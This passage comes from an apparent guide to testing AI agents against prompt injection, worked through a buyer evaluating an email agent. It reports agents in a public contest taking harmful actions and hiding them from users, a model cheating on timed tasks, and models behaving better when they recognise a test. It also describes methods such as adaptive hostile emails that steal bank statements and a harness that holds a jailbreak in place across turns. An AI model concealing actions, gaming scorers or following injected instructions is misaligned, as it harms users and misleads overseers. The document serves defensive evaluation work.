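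SecureIQLab installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings and discloses any departure from them. Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results. A vendor can withdraw only for a few stated reasons, and if it withdraws after testing, the report lists it as "Tested, not published". That rule would have helped the buyer of the email agent, who learned about the third security firm only by asking. SecureIQLab pays for the testing, but it also sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing, which gives it some reason to want results that vendors like.

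The plan is less precise about the attacks. Testers will run each case several times and combine automated scripts with manual red-teaming, but the plan doesn't specify how many attempts they will make or how far they will adapt the attacks to each product. It also grades products instead of setting a pass mark. Blocking and logging an attack earns 100%, blocking it without a log earns 75%, and logging it without blocking it earns 25%. Giving credit for logs may be reasonable for comparing products, since a log helps a company respond to an attack, but a buyer can't tell from the grade whether a product is good enough.

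Before seeing any results, the buyer has to decide for itself how much testing to do and what counts as a pass. It writes down that it will test the agent on 60 mailboxes, with up to 20 hostile emails for each. The agent passes if it leaks an invented bank statement from no more than one mailbox. If it fails, the company will use it only with a setting that makes the user approve every outgoing message. The buyer can calculate whether 60 mailboxes are enough to tell a safe agent from an unsafe one, but the plan should fix the number in advance, whatever it is. Otherwise, a tester could stop at 60 if there have been no leaks, but keep going after two leaks until the rate looks better.

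### Develop the attacks on some cases and test them on others

Attackers improve by learning from failure, so the tester must be able to do so too. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much this helps. Their benchmark, presented at the ICML machine learning conference, has one AI model attack another in 21 scenarios, for up to 15 rounds each. The attacker remembers every earlier round, while the defender starts afresh each time, as an email agent might when it handles each message separately.

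They pitted three models against each other in 945 contests. If they counted only the first round, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, depending on the defender. By the 15th round, it was 7.9% against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was still rising. (Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, in the conference abstract.)

Some of that increase could have come from repetition alone, so they ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 tries but couldn't see the earlier ones succeeded in none. Sending each attack many times is therefore not enough to call a test adaptive.

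If a tester keeps adapting an email until it works on one particular mailbox, however, the success may depend on a quirk of that mailbox. To address this, CAISI developed its attacks on a random selection of tasks and measured the 81% on tasks it had held back. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about a victim's set-up.

The buyer's tester can do the same with 80 mailboxes, using 20 for practice and holding back the other 60. The tester then runs the best attacks from practice on the 60. This simulates a criminal who sends the same email to many customers well, but it is too weak a test against someone who targets one executive and rewrites the email after every failure. The buyer's plan therefore lets the tester keep adapting within the 20 emails allowed for each mailbox. The tester records the result of the first email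 separately, so the buyer gets a result for each kind of attacker.

Validators who run adaptive attacks on only some of their test cases should choose those cases at random. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that several defences with low attack success rates under static attack had rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive attack. The static rates came from 420 cases. Adaptive attacks on all 420 would have cost too much, so the researchers used 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. Some of the rise may therefore come from the choice of cases.

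Attacks that worked on another system are an easy starting point, but they can't replace attacks developed against the system being tested. Jain and colleagues saved attacks from 62 successful contests and replayed them word for word. The attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time against the model they had beaten and 11.8% of the time against other models. This gap is a reason for caution about Anthropic's browser figures for Opus 4.8, which are based on replayed attacks, although successive models from one company are probably more alike than models from different companies.

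How resistant the original target was also matters. After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the public competition behind the IPI benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The vendor bought its forty attack ideas from another firm, so the buyer should ask that firm which systems they had beaten. If they had beaten only weak models, we would expect them to fail against the email agent.

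### People, software or a fixed list

The tester can hire people, run attack software or use an existing list of attacks.

| Attacker | Cost | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Very low, and anyone can rerun it | Known weaknesses, and ones that return after an update | Anything specific to this defence |
| Software | Moderate, and rises with the number of queries | Variations on an idea, across many cases with equal effort | Ideas the attacking model doesn't have or refuses to write |
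| People | High | New ideas, and weaknesses in how the product's parts fit together | Cases that bored or hurried testers skip |

The Arena gives the best recent picture of what human attackers can do. Dziemian and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that 464 participants, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made 271,588 attempts against 13 models over three weeks. They succeeded 8,648 times and broke every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian adds in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026) that successes continued at a roughly constant rate, so the contest ended before the attackers ran out of ideas.

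*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an even larger contest held the year before, which drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in a month. The organiser, Gray Swan (2025), counted 62,000 successes and awarded $171,800. In both contests, the prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the cost of the platform and the models. But few email vendors could attract hundreds of attackers, and a professional team will charge much more per success.

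In most of the Arena's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official attack success rate, but in almost half of those cases its reply didn't meet the other criteria. Those cases still matter to a buyer worried about stolen bank statements, because noticing the theft a minute later doesn't undo it.

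Other rules helped the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to an attacker with a single turn. That seems right given how much the attackers knew, but the concealment rule and beginners' attempts pushed the rates down. Opus 4.5's rate was only 0.5%, but at least one attacker broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

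A few skilled attackers can make a large difference to a test's results. One participant in the Arena came up with a kind of attack that, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A two-person team hired for a week might not include anyone that skilled.

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares the combined results of hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

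The same contest also shows why people's average success rate is a poor measure of a defence. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no filter and 23.8% with PromptGuard. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. More probably, different people tried the two versions, or someone submitted many variations of an attack that worked, since the contest gave prizes for the shortest successful attack.

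CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* values contests mainly as a source of new attacks, because leading models increasingly resist known ones. Software can then test the new attacks widely. AutoDojo does this cheaply, using a language model to infer the likely type of defence from which attacks have worked and then write a new version. The only feedback it receives is whether each attack succeeded. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but AutoDojo achieved a 28.0% success rate.

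Automated attackers can miss weaknesses too. *MetaPI* (2026) used a GPT model as the attacker and reported a success rate of only 29%, because the model often refused to write attacks. A vendor that used such a model could mistake its refusals for the product's strength. Using several attackers helps. Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks with three attacking models as with the best single one, though they also ran three times as many contests.

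For the email agent, the buyer hires one experienced red-teamer for the two weeks and gives them software to try their best attack ideas across the mailboxes. The vendor's 520 emails are still worth sending because they take only an hour and would show whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability.

### The harness and the budget

A harness is the software around an attacker or a model that supplies prompts, tools and memory, and tries again when something fails. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) argues that a test result can't be understood without information about the harness.

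OpenAI advises that a claim to withstand experts should be tested with the strongest attack those experts could credibly mount, including any harness they would build. Its main security example is UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, which worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak into each conversation and kept it in place over many turns, even after the safeguards had blocked something. Someone who typed the same jailbreak by hand might have seen the model recover after a few turns and concluded that the safeguards worked.

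The defender's harness matters just as much. Jain and colleagues ran an open competition in which every team built its own software around the same model, gpt-oss-20b. Success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defending harnesses, and by 23.3 points between the best and worst attacking ones. This is another reason to attack the finished email agent rather than just the model inside it. If the buyer wants to compare two agents, the tester should use the same procedure, tools and budget for both, but let the attacks adapt to each.

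An attacker's success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts allowed. In Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. CAISI saw a smaller effect when it repeated five attacks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

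The attacker need not have an unlimited budget. Nasr and colleagues gave theirs plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. That is a fair question for researchers, but a buyer also needs to know the difficulty, since almost any defence can be broken with enough time and resources. OpenAI warns that a test with too large a budget can overstate both how likely and how severe a problem is. This argument is correct, although vendors have an obvious interest in making it.

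UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. A test that set no limit on attackers' effort and recorded only whether anyone eventually succeeded would have given both models the same result, even though many more would-be attackers would fail against one than the other.

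The tester can report the success rate at several budgets rather than choosing one, say after one, five and 20 emails, along with the hours of practice behind them. OpenAI also recommends giving the expected cost per success where testers can measure it. If a hostile email costs ten cents to write and send, and one in 200 works, a successful attack costs about $20. That would be worth spending to steal bank statements but not a restaurant booking. If the success rate is still climbing at the largest budget, the tester should say so in the report, because the final figure then depends on where the testing stopped and doesn't show the most an attacker could achieve.

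### Make sure the attacks can work

If the tester finishes the two weeks and no statement has left any mailbox, the agent may be very secure. It's also possible that the attack software had a bug, the hostile emails landed in a folder the agent never opens, or the red-teamer wasn't very skilled. A positive control, in which the tester runs the same procedure on a system known to be vulnerable, helps distinguish these explanations. If the attacks fail there too, the tester can't conclude anything about the agent from the original result.

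*RAISED* (2026), a paper on a training method that makes agents more resistant to prompt injection, reports tests with published attack software that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the software never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly leaves this result out of its claims, stating that a failed attack run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and describes the question as open.

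The undefended models in Nasr and colleagues' table are positive controls. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time with no defence and 47% of the time with Spotlighting, which is some evidence that Spotlighting helps. The fixed attack had a success rate of 0% in both cases, so it provides no evidence about whether Spotlighting helps. SecureIQLab's plan includes a quick check before the main test that each product is intercepting traffic and blocks simple attacks. That check is worth doing to confirm that the product is switched on, but it can't show that the harder attacks would have succeeded without the product.

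As a control, the tester can run the same attacks on the test copy of the email agent with the vendor's filters off. If they fail there too, the model may be resisting them without the filters, or the attacks may be bad. The tester needs to try them on a weaker target to find out which.

A very weak target is too easy a control, though. The attacks that beat Qwen3 VL in the Arena would have passed such a check and still been useless against Opus 4.5. A better control is close to the real product, such as a copy in which the vendor has undone one past security fix without telling the red-teamer which one. If the red-teamer finds the hole within the two weeks, the buyer has good reason to think the red-teamer would have found a similar one in the real agent.

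### Check the scoring by hand

Attack software can learn to raise its automatic score in ways that reveal nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ, where an attack succeeded if it made the model output a particular phrase. The scoring rewarded anything that made the phrase more likely, and the software learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, since models tend to echo recent input. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases, and in the contest, human judges settled appeals where the automatic scoring had failed.

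Models under test can exploit a scorer in the same way. OpenAI cites METR's measurement of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete. The initial estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about six after reviewers removed the successes in which the model had cheated.

Scoring can also miss successful attacks. In one of Jain and colleagues' contests, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to reveal a password and then included it while explaining how to format a connection. A scorer that looked for refusals would have counted this as a successful defence. The researchers' own automatic checks sometimes missed secrets that appeared inside a refusal, and sometimes counted a harmless approval as a failure. If a bug in a test case makes the harmful action impossible, the agent also gets credit for resisting an attack that couldn't have worked. For this reason, CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo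 and repairing bugs in its scenarios before they relied on it.

The dummy mail server is an unusually reliable way to score the email test, because it shows whether a bank statement arrived there. The agent's own account is much less reliable, given how often agents in the Arena hid what they had done. But checking only for an attached statement would miss an agent that pastes the account balance into a reply or puts the figures into a web link. The tester should therefore give each invented statement unique numbers and search for them in everything that leaves the mailbox.

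A person should then read every apparent success and a random sample of the failures, ideally without knowing which version of the agent produced them. The tester should pay particular attention to near misses, such as a draft with the statement attached that the agent never sent. The buyer's plan has to say beforehand whether a near miss counts. The buyer decides that near misses don't count towards the pass mark, but the tester must report them, because the agent might have sent the draft if the email had been slightly different.

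## Calculating what the result can show

The vendor reports no successes in 520 attacks. The buyer's own tester will soon attack 60 mailboxes, and the agent will pass if there is at most one leak. The buyer can use simple arithmetic to work out how weak the agent could be and still produce the vendor's result or pass the buyer's test.

### How high the rate could still be

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attacks are independent, all 520 fail with probability (1 − *p*)^520. This probability shrinks as *p* grows. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the buyer solves

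(1 − *p*)^520 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057

The 95% upper confidence bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.57%, because that probability would also depend on what the buyer had reason to believe before the test.

The bound can also be estimated without a calculator. Taking logarithms of both sides gives 520 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/520. In general, after *n* trials with no events, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and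 have treated more than 30 patients.

The bound depends on using the right *n*. The vendor's 520 attack emails tested the agent and its mail filter together. The agent read only 120 of them, which gives an upper bound of 2.5%. Those 120 used at most forty ideas. If all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the agent has faced at most forty independent trials, and its upper bound is at least 7.2%.

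The same calculation applies to larger vendors. The Decoder's headline about Claude Opus 5 was based on a test of 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded, with ten tries at each. The upper bound on the share of scenarios where such an attacker would succeed is 2.3%. This is a good result, but it is still consistent with a weakness in one of every fifty scenarios.

A bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, so it doesn't cover an attacker who uses a new method. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally separate performance on a fixed set of questions from performance across a wider population of similar ones, according to the news site Executive Gov. The vendor knows how its agent did on those 520 emails, but the 0.57% is an estimate for other emails of the same kind.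 It doesn't hold if the 520 are an unrepresentative sample.

The result also depends on how many successful attacks the scorer detects. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods, OpenAI's moderation classifier detected only 13 of 48. If the vendor's scorer detected the same share, zero recorded successes in 520 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 0.57% ÷ (13/48), or about 2.1%.

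### How often a weak system gets a clean result

If one attack in a thousand succeeds, the chance that a vendor's test of 520 attacks records no successes is 0.999^520, or about 59%. A thief who emails the attack to 10,000 customers can expect about ten successes.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calls this the probability of false certification. To get it below 5%, a tester needs 2,995 independent trials if the true rate is 0.1%, or 299 if the true rate is 1%. The vendor's 520 trials would therefore be enough if they were independent and the buyer cared only about rates of 1% or more.

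The buyer can check its own plan in the same way. The agent passes if it leaks a statement from at most one of the 60 mailboxes. The chance of passing is (1 − *p*)^60 + 60*p*(1 − *p*)^59, where *p* is now the share of all such mailboxes that this red-teamer could break with 20 emails each.

| Share of mailboxes the red-teamer could break | Chance that the agent passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% |
| 1% | 88% |
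| 2% | 66% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 1% |

The plan is very good at catching an agent that would leak from 10% of mailboxes. It is less good at catching one that would leak from 5%, which would pass about one time in five. It would also wrongly fail a 1% agent about one time in eight. A stricter pass mark would catch more bad agents but fail more good ones. Only a larger test improves both. With 100 mailboxes and a limit of two leaks, the 5% agent would pass 12% of the time and the 1% agent 92%. The buyer is mainly worried about agents with leak rates around 10%, so it keeps the test at 60 mailboxes.

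### Attackers who keep trying

A 0.5% chance of success per attempt is below the vendor's upper bound, but it gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts, by the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran much the same test on Llama 2 as Chouldechova and colleagues. They sent 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak, and none succeeded on a single try, which is the correct result for someone who asks once. When they asked for 100 responses to each request, at a common default setting for randomness, an AI judge counted 25 of the 50 requests as successes.

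Repeating a request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and a request counts as a success when any of its 100 responses is flagged, about 63% of requests would count as successes even if every response were harmless. The 50% is a rough figure because Nguyen and colleagues hadn't established how accurate their judge was, and some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

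The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others, which isn't true of real attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card reports the browser results both by attempt and by environment, so a reader can compare the formula's prediction with what happened in ten attempts. All the models in this table ran with extended thinking.

| Model | Success per attempt | Success in ten tries, if independent | Share of environments actually broken |
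|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no safeguards | 31.5% | 97.7% | 62.8% |
| Opus 4.8, safeguards | 0.5% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4.7, safeguards | 4.2% | 34.9% | 12.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6, safeguards | 23.6% | 93.2% | 46.5% |
| Mythos Preview, no safeguards | 5.9% | 45.6% | 14.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, by a factor of three for Mythos Preview. Injections that never reached the model don't count, so some environments may have had fewer than ten counted attempts. But this could explain the gap for unprotected Opus 4.8 only if fewer than three in ten injections reached the model.

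More likely, the successes were concentrated in the weaker environments, as they were in the coding test. The figures for Opus 4.8 would fit a case where attacks succeeded about half the time in 81 environments and never in the other 48. The average success rate would then be 31.5%. Ten tries in each environment would break nearly all of the 81, and further tries would not break any of the 48.

This affects who should worry about a rate of 0.5%. Suppose a certain email always works against one customer's mailbox in 200 and never works against the rest. A thief who sends it 200 times to one customer picked at random still has a 0.5% chance of success. A thief who sends it once to each of 200 customers picked at random has a 63% chance of at least one success.

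Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better formula for repeated attempts. They let the success rate vary from one request to another according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If an attacker has broken a share *S* of the requests after *n* tries at each, the predicted share after *N* tries is

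1 − (1 − *S*)(*n*/*N*)^α

The tester estimates α from how the successes are spread across requests. A low α means that many requests are close to immune, so further tries add little. Suppose an attacker has broken 40% of scenarios after 100 tries each. With α at 0.4, the formula predicts 76% after 1,000 tries, but with α at 0.1 it predicts only 52%. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, and were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a naive method.

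They also found that the attack more likely to succeed on one try can be less likely to succeed over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a crude method that makes small random changes to the prompt had a lower success rate than a more sophisticated attack at first, but a higher one by the 15th try. The success rate on a single try is therefore a poor guide to which attack a criminal willing to make many attempts would choose.

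Their model still assumes that the attacker learns nothing between tries, which the control experiment by Jain and colleagues gives good reason to doubt. The simple formula can therefore overstate the success of repeated attacks when some targets are nearly immune, or understate it when the attacker learns from earlier tries. For the email agent, measuring success after one, five and 20 emails, as the buyer's tester plans to do, is safer than calculating the later figures from the first.

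### What counts as one trial

Attacks that resemble one another tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated attacks. Survey statisticians have a standard correction. If *n* attacks come in groups of *m*, the effective number of independent trials is roughly

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. The vendor's 520 emails came in 40 groups of 13 wordings each. If ρ is only 0.1, the emails are equivalent to 520/2.2, or about 236, independent trials, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of around 1.3% rather than 0.57%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 40 independent trials, one per group.

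Kaur warns that this correction is a rough guide, because the exact formula for the bound requires a whole number of independent trials. A more careful analyst would report the exact bound on the raw count and add a second bound from a model that accounts for the grouping. If none of the 520 attempts succeeds, ρ can't be estimated from the results, because there is no variation to compare within and between groups. The vendor would have to estimate it from a version of the product that sometimes fails, such as the test copy with its filters off.

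The correction can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared two ways of calculating the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary by chance from one test to another. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled when he accounted for questions that shared a passage. On another reading test, it rose by only about 10%. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. Many testers still don't make such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

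A report's numerator and denominator can also count different things. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tried 328 held-out prompts and reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. Counted by prompt, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of them were harmful.

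Users receive responses, so the rate per response is closer to what they would want to know. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts could have produced between four and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The card describes some clustering, with about half of the responses to one of the four prompts being harmful, but the total number of harmful responses is needed to calculate the rate.

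Adaptive attacks need yet another unit, the campaign. If a red-teamer sends a hundred emails, each based on the response to the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial because they are neither independent nor alike. A second trial has to start again with a different person, or with software that retains nothing from the first attempt. Kaur says the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse this arithmetic in its own favour is to count each email as a trial.

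### How far a failed attack should change the buyer's mind

The buyer can use an upper bound to see what it can't rule out. To know how much a result should change its opinion of the agent, the buyer needs the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the agent is unsafe divided by its probability if the agent is acceptable.

Let q1 be the chance that an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A campaign fails against the unsafe system with probability 1 − q1 and against the acceptable one with probability 1 − q0. If *n* independent campaigns all fail, each of those probabilities multiplies by itself *n* times, so the likelihood ratio is

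[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^*n*

The buyer multiplies its earlier odds that the agent is unsafe by this likelihood ratio. Suppose the buyer first thought the agent equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable (odds of 1 to 1), and a campaign with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1 then fails. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so the odds that the agent is unsafe fall to 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

Kaur measures evidence in bits. When an attack fails, each bit of evidence halves the odds that the system is unsafe. The success rates in this table are Kaur's illustrations, not results from real tests.

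| Test | q1 | q0 | Failed trials | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Campaign that separates the two well | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 3.17 |
| Campaign that separates them poorly | 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 | 2.92 |

One failed campaign of the first kind is slightly stronger evidence than five of the second, even though both kinds break nine unsafe systems in ten and so look equally good by attack success rate. If q0 were also 90%, a campaign would break safe and unsafe systems equally often, so the ratio would be exactly 1 and a failed campaign would provide no evidence.

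The same applies when an attack succeeds. The likelihood ratio is then q1/q0, which is 9 for the first campaign and about 1.06 for the second. An attack can have a high success rate against every system because the scoring rule counts harmless replies as successes, or because the attack budget is so large that no product could withstand it. A vendor that claims to have survived "an attack with a 90% success rate" should be able to say how often the attack succeeds against a product the vendor would consider acceptable.

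The tester can estimate q1 with positive controls, though Kaur found that laboratories seldom report how often their attacks succeed on them. If the red-teamer finds the planted hole in one copy of the email agent, the 95% lower bound on q1 is only 5%. Finding the hole in all ten of ten separate copies would raise the bound to 74%. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, q1 would also be lower for the real target than for the control. q0 is harder to measure, because the tester first needs a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. If the tester can only put an upper limit on q0, it is sensibly cautious to use that limit, because it gives the weakest evidence the failed campaign could provide.

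For the buyer, these rates depend partly on one red-teamer's skill. By the earlier table, a pass on 60 mailboxes is about 64 times as likely from an agent at 1% as from one at 10%. The table covers only what this red-teamer could break, so the result is less conclusive than that factor suggests. Suppose the red-teamer has a one in five chance of missing a weakness that other skilled attackers would find, and so breaking nothing. An unsafe agent would then pass about 21% of the time and an acceptable one about 90% of the time, which would reduce the factor from 64 to about four. Testing more mailboxes with the same red-teamer could never raise it above five. A second red-teamer, working separately on 60 more, would raise it to about 18 if the agent passed both tests.

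### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur's main argument is that a tester can calculate in advance what a benchmark could show, so people are wrong both to rely on every clean benchmark and to dismiss them all. What a benchmark could show depends mostly on how rare the harm is. This table gives the number of independent trials a clean result needs to meet each of two standards. The last column compares a system at the stated rate with one at half that rate.

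| Rate the tester wants to rule out | To keep false certification below 5% | To cut the odds that the system is unsafe tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Each tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many trials. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, meets both standards at a rate of 1% and neither at 0.1%. If 100,000 trials are the most anyone can run, a clean result can't even halve the odds when the rate is below about one in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks. Most prompt injection rates that vendors publish are far higher. For those, the usual problem with a clean benchmark result is that the attacks are stale or repetitive, and adding more of the same prompts won't fix that.

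Kaur finds that, if the unsafe rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful response. Both results favour the safer system at that rate. An unsafe system would produce about five harmful responses in 520 and an acceptable one two or three, so a single harmful response is fewer than expected from either. With these assumptions, one harmful response in 520 counts against the system only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%. If the question is whether anyone can break the product at all, one reproducible success is enough to show that someone can, and no number of failed attempts can rule it out.

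Kaur acknowledges that the argument assumes roughly independent trials and relies on harm rates from sparse published estimates. The mathematics is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983. Kaur also leaves open whether adaptive attacks could find rare harms with far fewer trials than the table requires, which would move the boundary. A benchmark run that finds no harms puts an upper bound on the harm rate in live use only if its prompts resemble the inputs the product will receive.

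Kaur works for APIsec, a security company, and such companies may benefit from the conclusion that skilled attack campaigns are better value than benchmarks. The formulas are simple enough for readers to check, but they should question the values of q1 and q0, because these determine how much better a campaign looks and nobody has measured them for most real tests.

### Bounding one system and comparing two

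Showing that one product's failure rate is lower than a rival's can take far more trials than showing that it is low. A product that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. To detect that another system has half that rate, a tester needs 3,679 trials of each system. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. With 520 prompts, the chance of detecting it is 22.6%.

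The comparison is harder because both counts vary by chance. In 520 trials, a 1% system would have about five failures on average and a 0.5% system two or three, and luck can easily reverse them. For two systems with rates *a* and *b*, the number of trials needed for each is about

6.18 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

The 6.18 comes from the 80% and 5% chosen above. The squared difference in the denominator has the largest effect on the number of trials needed, since halving the gap between two systems roughly quadruples it.

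Published comparisons often fall well short of this. In the coding tests for the Opus 4.8 card, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios (57.5%) and against Opus 4.7 in 24 (60%). With 40 scenarios, each percentage has a standard error of nearly eight points. If a reader treats the two results as separate samples, a test of this size has a good chance of detecting a real difference only if it is around 30 points or more.

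When both systems can be tested on the same cases, Miller recommends comparing their results case by case instead of comparing their averages. This removes much of the variation that arises because some cases are hard for every system. If the two sets of results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, it halves both the variance of the difference and the number of cases needed. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations, including the corrections for repeated samples and for making many comparisons at once.

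If the buyer also wanted to know whether a rival's agent was better, its 60 mailboxes would not be enough. If an agent leaks in none of them, its leak rate is probably below 5%. But distinguishing a 5% leak rate from a 1% rate would take about 220 mailboxes per agent, or perhaps half as many if both agents were tested on the same ones. The reduction could be much smaller, because leaks are rare and the two agents may well fail on different mailboxes.

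## Testing whether the result holds in production

The buyer's tester runs the planned test through an ordinary customer account with the vendor's default settings. The agent leaks an invented bank statement from one of the 60 mailboxes, so it passes. This result gives a 95% upper bound of 7.7% on the share of such mailboxes that this red-teamer could break.

The buyer's staff won't use the default settings. The buyer wants to replace the vendor's mail filter with its own, connect the agent to a shared calendar, and give it standing instructions about how to treat customers. Any of these changes could reduce transfer, the degree to which a result from a controlled test holds in live use.

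| What differs | Likely error in the test | Sign of the error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Too favourable if customers lack some that the test had, too harsh if they have more | The report doesn't list the safeguards, or the product sells some separately | Send the same attacks to the tested and live versions, and log what blocked each one |
| System prompt | Either way | The buyer or vendor has edited the standing instructions | Rerun the attacks with the live instructions |
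| Tools and permissions | Usually too favourable | The live agent can open systems that the test left out | List everything the agent's login can open, and attack through each route |
| Data | Either way | Test messages are shorter, tidier or in fewer languages than real ones | Put the attacks among copies of real mail with the personal details replaced |
| Attackers | Too favourable if real attackers can try for longer, too harsh if testers had inside help | The success rate was still rising at the end, or testers had special access | Report several budgets, and repeat the best attacks from an ordinary account |
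| Model updates | Either way | The version or date doesn't match, or saved prompts get different replies | Replay saved attacks, then develop new ones |
| Evaluation awareness | Usually too favourable | The model mentions being tested, or a judge can tell test sessions from real ones | Use the live software and instructions, and compare the sessions with real use |

Many of these errors can make the vendor's figure either too high or too low, so the buyer can't allow for them by adding a safety margin.

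### Safeguards and system prompts

The version of a safeguard can matter more than the model. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the original safeguards, but only 2.0% against the older and weaker Sonnet 4 with the improved ones. A buyer who checked only the model's name would have wrongly ranked Opus 4.5 as the more secure of the two.

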